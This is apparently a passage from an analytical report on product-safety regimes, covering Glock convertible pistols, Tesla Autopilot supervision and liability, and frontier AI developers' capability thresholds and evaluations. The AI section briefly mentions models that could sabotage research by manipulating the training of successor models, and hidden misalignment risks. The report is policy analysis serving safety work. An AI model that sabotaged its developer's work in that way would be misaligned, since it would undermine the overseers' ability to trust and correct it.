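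Judge Adubato's reasoning is the most open to challenge on appeal. She distinguished Mexico's case by citing the claim that Glock "deliberately designed" its pistols to be easy to convert, and concluded that such facts "approach" the culpable participation the Supreme Court requires. But a company that refuses to make crime harder does not necessarily want the crime to succeed, and Mexico lost because its allegations showed no more than indifference. New Jersey's aiding and abetting claim looks weak if the evidence shows only that Glock knew its pistols were being converted and did nothing. Evidence of marketing that celebrates automatic fire would help the state more.

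New Jersey also counts a breach of its own product liability law as a violation that triggers the predicate exception. This would let the state argue that the design is defective without meeting the Act's rule that a criminal shooting has only one legal cause. A higher court could object that this makes the rule pointless, especially since the Act's exceptions must be read consistently with one another.

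In October 2025 Everytown relayed reports that Glock would stop making nearly all its existing pistols by the end of November and replace them with a "V Series". Glock mentioned only "necessary product updates", while industry insiders guessed that the new models would resist switches. Everytown wanted to see tests first. If the redesign works, it would support the states' claim that Glock already had a safer alternative. But it would not change the pistols already in circulation, and other companies now sell similar ones.

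### Bans on selling convertible pistols

California acted before the courts had settled who is liable. Since 1 July 2026, its dealers may not sell semiautomatic pistols that people can readily convert into machine guns with an add-on device. The law, AB 1127, identifies these pistols partly by an internal part. In practice it covers Glock's pistols and others of the same pattern, according to *NRA Files Lawsuit Challenging California's Glock Ban* (2025), a statement from NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm.

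New York passed a law in 2024 that exposes makers of easily converted pistols to lawsuits, and in 2026 it added a ban on sales. From 31 May 2027, a dealer who sells a convertible pistol can face up to seven years in prison, according to The Shooting Wire's *SAF Files Lawsuit Challenging New York Glock Ban* (2026). The State Police must publish a yearly list of these pistols, so dealers will know which ones are banned.

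Connecticut's ban was less clear. Glock argued that the ban should not apply to its pistols and was unconstitutionally vague if it did, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*. The company also complained that state officials gave no clear answer when it asked about particular models, as Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban* reports. CPSC's saw rule avoided such disputes with a test that any manufacturer could run in advance. None of these state laws appears to set a comparable test for how hard a pistol must be to convert.

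#### The constitutional challenges

The Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms gives gun makers and owners an argument that saw makers do not have. The Supreme Court requires gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation, and challengers argue that this forbids banning weapons in common use for lawful purposes. They say a state can't ban one of the most popular handguns in America just because criminals illegally alter some of them. Alan Gottlieb of the Second Amendment Foundation, which is challenging New York's law, wants the state to pursue the criminals instead. States answer that they are regulating what companies sell and that people remain free to own other handguns.

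Federal courts have so far declined to block state Glock bans. In California, the Justice Department sued on the day the ban took effect, and a judge refused to block it immediately. She wanted more argument on whether the department could bring such a case and left the Second Amendment question open, according to *Federal Judge Lets California’s Glock Ban Stand* (2026) in AmmoLand, a pro-gun outlet. In Maryland, a judge declined to suspend a similar ban that starts on 1 January 2027, according to CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect* (2026). Marylanders may keep the pistols they already own.

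On 30 September 2026 a federal judge blocked Connecticut's ban on the sale of convertible pistols as "likely unconstitutional", according to *Glock Wins Bid To Block Conn. Convertible Pistol Sale Ban* (Keller, 2026). The ban applied only to newly made pistols. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) quotes Judge Kari Dooley as writing that the state had not explained why a pistol made one day needed no regulation while an identical one made 24 hours later was too dangerous to sell. This is a demanding standard for a product rule, because new safety standards often exempt older products, as the ride standard does, when replacing everything at once costs too much. If courts treat the exemption as a sign that the hazard isn't serious, states will have a reason to write harsher laws.

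The challenges also threaten requirements for the devices that Vernick and colleagues studied. California keeps a roster of handguns that dealers may sell, and new models needed a loaded-chamber indicator and a magazine safety to be added. In April 2023 Judge Dana Sabraw blocked both requirements, finding that they probably violated the Second Amendment because they kept Californians from buying modern handguns in common use. An appeals court is still reviewing his order, according to AmmoLand's *California’s New Glock Ban Returns to Judge Who Blocked Handgun Roster* (2026). In August 2026 gun-rights groups asked the same judge to block the ban on convertible pistols.

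Much depends on what "common use" means. AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Split Could Push California Magazine Ban Before Supreme Court* (2026) reports that one federal appeals court struck down New Jersey's ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds in July 2026, after another had upheld California's. Under the challengers' reading, a popular design gets strong protection, so a manufacturer that sells millions of pistols before anyone notices a hazard would be harder to regulate than one that sells a few hundred, although the popular pistol can do more harm.

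#### A duty for printer makers

California has also passed a law on 3D printers, which people can use to make guns and conversion devices. Under AB 2047, which the governor signed in September 2026, new printers may eventually have to check each design file and refuse to print these items. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), the requirement depends on ASTM International, which also published the ride standard, publishing a standard for the technology. The state must then find that the technology is feasible and write performance rules, and the sales restriction would start a year later.

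The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubts that the technology could ever work as intended. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* notes that automated checks could mistake ordinary tubes and brackets for gun parts. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the state can stop looking, and the requirement may never take effect.

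## Driver assistance: software that relies on an attentive user

American gun law relies on owners to handle a dangerous tool carefully, while driver-assistance software does most of the driving and relies on a person to notice when it is about to make a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering, which Tesla calls Autosteer. When both are on, the car keeps its lane and its distance, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to brake or steer at any moment.

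### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road the whole time, even if software is steering and controlling the speed. At Level 3, the software monitors the road under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, although a Level 4 system works only in certain places or conditions.

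Tesla described Autopilot as Level 2. The level reflects how the designer has divided the work between the driver and the software, and is a poor measure of how well the software drives. The driver of a Level 2 car still has to watch for serious mistakes, even though the car may go for weeks without making one.

### Why better software can mean worse supervision

If driver-assistance software lets the car drift out of its lane every few miles, the driver stays alert. If the software almost never fails, the driver has nothing to do, and nothing bad happens when he looks away, so he is likely to look away more often and for longer. When the software then misses a hazard, he has to look up, work out what is happening and choose a response, while a driver who was already watching only has to respond.

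Suppose the software misses a dangerous hazard once every 1,000 miles, and the driver fails to catch 1 in 100 of these misses. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. Now suppose that better software misses a hazard only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver has relaxed and fails to catch 1 in 5. The car crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, although the software is ten times better. (These numbers are invented. The improvement reduces crashes only if the driver's failure rate rises less than tenfold.)

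British engineers assume a 1 in 10 failure rate for people responding to an alarm. But a driver supervising software may get no alarm, because software cannot warn of a hazard it has not detected.

### What the crash data show

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, looked for this problem in real crashes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was initially thought to have been on. Investigators studied 446 of them in detail, using video, event recorders and data logs. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's accounts and any data it supplied.

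In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long before the impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Time left to start braking, at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 8 seconds or more |
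| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 3 to 8 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 0 to 3 seconds |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | Too late to stop |

The last column is an illustration and does not come from NHTSA. If a stationary obstacle comes into view T seconds before impact, a driver travelling at speed v who can brake at a rate a must start braking within

t = T − v / (2a)

A car travelling at 62 mph (27.7 metres per second) and braking hard at 7 metres per second squared stops within the distance it would cover in about 2 seconds at its initial speed (v / (2a)). In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver would therefore have had at least 3 seconds to react and still stop in time.

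Investigators could identify the driver's response in 135 of these crashes. In 82 percent of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. On the same assumptions, one second of braking would slow a car only from 62 mph to about 46 mph.

NHTSA also found that these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. A driver could therefore pass the checks without paying enough attention to avoid a crash.

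These crash records leave out every trip on which the driver caught the software's mistake, so the 82 percent does not measure how often Autopilot drivers are inattentive. Drivers also look at their phones in cars without Autopilot. Finding out whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less likely would require comparing crash rates per mile on similar roads with and without it.

Tesla's data cannot settle this either, because the company mostly receives automatic crash reports only when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA therefore relied on how the crashes happened and on a comparison with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with software that works in a wide range of conditions.

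Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. The wheel resisted when they tried to turn it, and Autosteer switched off if they pushed harder. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping automatically. In 111 of the 956 crashes, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Investigators studied 55 of these in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

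### The 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US models with Autopilot, an estimated 2,031,220 cars. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla and the regulator thus treated drivers' foreseeable inattention as a problem with the product.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

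- Drivers can choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. In this mode, overriding the steering by accident also turns off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
- The attention checks are stricter when the car approaches traffic controls off the highway.
- The car monitors the driver more closely just after he turns on Autopilot.
- A driver loses Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shut-offs for inattention, depending on whether the cabin camera is available.
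- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warnings are larger and higher on the screen.

Most of these changes make the driver pay more attention or penalise him for inattention. None of them confines Autopilot to highways. Blocking Autopilot from starting on unsuitable roads would work whether or not the driver was careful, so it would rank higher in the hierarchy of controls.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, as remedied by January 2026. Sturm Ruger's voluntary recall, by contrast, left many unrepaired revolvers in circulation.

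It is less clear that the remedy works. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation after identifying 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions, six were losses of control on slippery roads and five followed accidental steering overrides. The crashes show that the problem continued, but not whether it became rarer, because the number of miles those cars had driven is missing.

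NHTSA also tested cars before and after the remedy with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Owners had to turn on the single-pull setting themselves, and testers could change it while driving. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had ever calculated how many crashes each change would prevent. It is unclear whether the agency has since reached a conclusion about the remedy.

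NHTSA is separately investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to the stage that usually precedes a recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

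In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said McGee had admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Benavides's family and Angulo sued him separately and settled, so Tesla was the only defendant when their case against it reached a federal jury in Miami.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025), but she let the design and warning claims proceed. The warnings in the owner's manual seemed unambiguous to her, but the plaintiffs argued that drivers could not easily access them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025).

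#### The alleged defects

The plaintiffs said Tesla should have used the car's location to block Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a measure called *geofencing*. They also faulted Tesla for checking the driver's attention through his hands on the wheel instead of using a camera to track his eyes. Finally, they objected that the automatic emergency brake responded only to objects in the car's own lane, and the SUV was off the road.

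Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all these features, and that in tests even the most advanced cars of that year could not have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. This is a strong answer on emergency braking but a weaker one on geofencing and cameras, since a car could have one feature without the others, and neither has to stop the car to be useful. They might have prevented the crash by changing what McGee did beforehand, since he might have been less willing to search the floor if he had known he was steering by himself. Tesla called such claims speculation, and they can't be tested.

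The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, also argued that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA has criticized the name more mildly, noting that other companies use words such as "assist" and "team". The name matters legally because one of Florida's tests for a design defect is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Tesla has said that its features are for "fully attentive" drivers who hold the wheel, Carrier Management (2025) reported.

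#### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, according to the verdict sheet cited by Reuters. Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Under the EU's new product liability law, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million, because McGee's fault would not have reduced its liability.

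The victims in this case were bystanders, but most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It notes that in most states, comparative fault rules bar a driver with two thirds of the blame from collecting anything. When the driver is the one killed, the maker would therefore often pay nothing, even if a jury found the design partly at fault.

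Most of the $243 million is punitive damages. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement capped these at three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is three times all the compensation, or $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged. Tesla also argues that it owes no punitive damages at all.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida. The case was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

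Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

In its version of the innovation argument, Tesla says that a safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that manufacturers will drop such features if they have to pay for the harm those few cause. Tesla accepts that some risk compensation occurs but claims that the overall effect is good, which the available crash data are not enough to confirm. Rather than drop the software, a manufacturer worried about the verdict could add a camera or geofencing.

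### Does the blame fall on the nearest person?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people can protect automated systems in a similar way. When a complex system fails, the human closest to it may take most of the moral and legal blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish writes in a passage reproduced by the ethnography organisation EPIC. Elish based the idea on several well-known accidents and their media coverage.

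Her argument fits the accidental steering overrides well. A driver can turn the wheel slightly, switch off Autosteer without knowing it, and leave the road a few seconds later. The design made that mistake easy, and an investigator who recorded only "driver error" would miss the part that Tesla could fix.

McGee fits the description less well. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and he could have looked up at any time. Tesla argues that it gave clear and repeated warnings, which McGee neither read nor followed, and that a manufacturer cannot insure everyone against reckless drivers. Even without a manual, a licensed driver knows not to drive through a stop sign while searching the floor for a phone. If a warning placed no duty on the driver, manufacturers would have to design every car for people who do not look at the road.

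But a duty to pay attention does not make a driver able to do so for hours while software drives. If a manufacturer can foresee that many drivers will fail, it can reasonably be expected to add better checks, even though each of those drivers is also at fault. The jury's division of blame is consistent with this view. The warnings also went only to the driver, so they could not have helped the two people standing beside a parked car.

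## Frontier AI developers' own tiers: capability thresholds and the margin below them

Developers of frontier models are trying to decide in advance what is safe enough, because some of the harms they worry about, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help, are too large to learn from afterwards. The Miami jury, by contrast, judged Tesla's design after a death. The developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, unlike the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, which is based on the computing power used in training.

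Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

### Three frameworks

The table paraphrases the thresholds for deliberate misuse in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Anthropic column is based on the policy itself, and the other two are based on wording collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

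| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | *High*: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Weapons, upper level | Replaces the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | *Critical*: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | None |
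| Cyberattacks | None | *High*: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. *Critical*: does this against many hardened systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

All three companies also watch for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic has another threshold for models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, for example by manipulating how the company trains its next model.

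OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how a threshold is supposed to work. OpenAI tested the model against criteria it had set beforehand and rated its cyberattack capability High. It then added safeguards, opened a separate access programme for trusted users and published the test results.

Anthropic no longer names its tests in advance. It asks for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. For the lower weapons level, it promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (smaller programs that screen for dangerous content), rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model's parameters. At the upper level, the protections must cover more kinds of use, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be able to resist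 well-funded attackers.

Such safeguards don't depend on the user being careful or even well-meaning. For these few extreme harms, the companies have accepted most of the burden that American gun law puts on the owner, though exactly how much depends on what happens when a safeguard isn't ready.

### What Anthropic dropped about pausing

Anthropic's earlier policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, resembled an interlock, at least on paper. The company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were already in place. The policy included a commitment from earlier versions not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

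Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations by itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen".

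Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safety measures.

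Neither applies if a competitor with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind, which seems the most likely situation in a race. Anthropic can still pause in that case, and it added a sentence to the policy in April 2026 to make this clear. But an outsider can no longer show that the company has broken a commitment by pointing to a missing safeguard.

#### Marginal risk

The rewrite relies on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds when similar models already exist. OpenAI's framework uses the idea too. It makes sense because withholding a model does little good if anyone can get the same help elsewhere.

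Measuring risk against competitors can also let every developer justify keeping its model on the market. Suppose three companies offer equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the danger, because the other two would remain. All three models then stay available, although withdrawing them all might greatly reduce the danger. Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could weaken standards across the industry over time.

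Anthropic has put some limits on this argument. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and continues partly because its own share is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning easier to see, but they don't set a level of total risk at which the company would have to stop.

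### Keeping a distance from the line

A model can improve between tests, and a test can miss some of what it can do. If a developer waits for clear proof that a model has crossed a threshold, it will probably add safeguards too late, so developers need a margin below the threshold.

#### Testing early

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for tests to leave a margin of 6× in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power used in training with how efficiently the training method uses it. A model with an effective compute of 100 units would pass only if testers expected a similar model with 600 units to remain below the threshold.

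How much time this buys depends on the pace of progress. In an example in the current policy, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A 6× buffer would then last

ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years, or about 10 months.

If developers made two years' progress in one, effective compute would grow by 9 × 9 = 81 times a year, and the same buffer would last about 5 months. The company would have half as long to prepare its safeguards, even though the size of the buffer had not changed.

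Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. It admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Under the 2024 policy, the company would instead informally estimate how further training and research would change the test results. Removing a number the company could not measure was honest, but it left outsiders with no fixed margin to check.

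#### Abilities that tests miss

Testers also have to bring out everything a model can do, which researchers call *elicitation*. A model may fail a task because the tester gave it too little time or the wrong tools, and an attacker may try harder. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. In the policy it adopted that October, Anthropic told testers to match the effort it expected from real adversaries.

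The UK's AI Security Institute has tested successive models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anterola and colleagues report that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at the smaller budget may therefore succeed for an attacker who uses a larger one.

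| Model | Release | Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 |

Ten attempts are also too few to rule much out. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts about one time in 18 (0.75¹⁰ = 0.056). Anterola and colleagues list the models that scored zero as having a success rate below 5 percent, but showing that with 95 percent confidence would take 59 failures in a row. Showing a rate below 1 percent would take 299.

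A proposed common minimum for all companies would require stronger safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero at a budget of 100 million tokens. The lower end of the confidence interval must be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the requirement. With the chosen interval, however, a single success is always enough. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower limit of 0.25 percent. The rule is therefore more cautious than intended, which may be reasonable for a safety test.

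#### Treating a model as over the line

If tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer can assume that it has. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in 2025, when it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its High level for biology but applied that level's safeguards anyway. Anthropic had provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over its lower weapons threshold that May.

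OpenAI's cyber classifications followed the same pattern. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, although the model never completed the 32-step attack. The minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose would first have applied to an OpenAI model two months later, with GPT-5.5. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and in September it named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. That was about seven months after its first High launch, so a company that began building its Critical safeguards only after reaching High would have had little time to finish them.

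That spring, Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack three times as often as GPT-5.5 but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had listed advanced cyber ability as a possible serious risk and left the threshold for later, but it dropped the category in version 3.0. Anthropic still tests for these abilities and can restrict a model that has them, but its policy sets no level at which it must act.

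#### When the wording is too vague

Assuming the worst works only if people agree on what the threshold means. Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. In the system card of test results it published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic kept the CB-1 safeguards but said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes that threshold.

The upper level, CB-2, was even harder to apply. It covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, read literally, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help with new weapons. But it concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal wording did not match the danger it meant to describe.

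In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists for a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023, so a new model can still meet the threshold even if last year's models were nearly as good.

The new wording is clearer and probably closer to the real danger, since even a literature search could count as "significant help" under the old one. It is also harder for a model to meet, and Anthropic adopted it only after admitting that its models met the old wording. A company that interprets its own thresholds can always give good reasons for moving them. Such changes would be easier to trust if an outside body had to approve them.

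### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research but resolved it differently. In February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, as if the model might have crossed the threshold.

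The policy now has two tests, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and further acceleration is likely. In July 2026 the company added that a constant overall pace would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

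METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because the interval includes values both below and above 2, the measurement alone can't show whether the rate of progress had doubled.

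METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that they appeared to have crossed it, in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

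On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, the company had said, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

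Forecasting a crossing this way provides some of the margin that the 6× buffer once provided, because Anthropic can act before it has a model that is clearly over the threshold. But its obligations are limited. For models over this threshold, outside experts have to review any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also plans to log its own AI development much more closely. It has to delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

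### Why a capability is only a proxy

Critics from risk management object to the whole approach of basing tiers on capability. Safety engineers start with a tolerable accident rate and work back to how reliable a protection must be, as in the integrity levels for machinery. Developers who use capability thresholds start with the hazard, which is what the model can do. The risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards stop them and how much damage each success does. Two models with identical test scores can pose very different risks if anyone can download one while the other stays inside the company.

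In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare AI practice with established standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. They review the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sort the unresolved problems by whether scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to apply what everyone already accepts. They warn that some emerging AI practices may undermine the established frameworks.

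Ziosi and colleagues give foreseeable misuse as one example. A maker of table saws can list most of the ways people will misuse a saw, but a general-purpose model's abilities vary with the prompt, the tools attached to it and the product around it. They say that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Their paper deliberately offers no solutions and only names who should work on each problem, so it is better evidence of how much is missing than of what a good limit would look like.

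#### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so most could have improved a lot by copying their competitors.

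Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Their frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state a maximum probability and severity of harm, so that people could notice if a company later accepted more risk.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. They date from December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, which introduced regular risk reports that could have raised its score and weakened the commitment on pausing, which could have lowered it.

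Those reports still describe likelihood mostly in words. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and another catastrophe "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Such words are hard to combine into an overall probability. A catastrophe that requires two independent "unlikely" failures has a 1 in 25 chance if "unlikely" means 1 in 5, but a 1 in 10,000 chance if it means 1 in 100.

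### From a capability to an expected loss

Anterola and colleagues tried to connect the two approaches by calculating how much harm a model's cyber abilities would cause. For each type of attack, they define expected yearly harm as

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the damage from each success. The harm added by AI is E with the model minus E without it, summed over all types of attack. The calculation then has five steps.

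1. They take worldwide cybercrime without AI to cost $500 billion a year. This comes from an earlier study that combined surveys of victims with spending on defence, and its 90 percent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
2. They divide the total among ten types of attack by choosing values of N, P and h that add up to $500 billion.
3. They estimate how a model at the level of Mythos Preview would change those values if anyone could use it online. It increases the number of attempts and, for all but the most sophisticated attackers, the chance of success. They hold the damage per success constant.
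4. The added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. Low-skill crime such as phishing and common malware accounts for $49.65 billion, and more capable attackers, including states, for $18.25 billion.
5. They compare this with $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53.

If restricting access reduces the harm in proportion, the largest permitted exposure s, as a share of open public access, follows from

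s × $67.9 billion ≤ $1 billion, so s ≤ 0.015

The developer would have to keep effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under open public access. Admitting only 1.5 percent of customers would not necessarily achieve this, because a few skilled criminals could do more harm than millions of ordinary users.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. In the table, the last column divides $1 billion by the added harm.

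| Assumption | Added harm per year | Permitted exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| AI defences prevent half of the added low-skill crime | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
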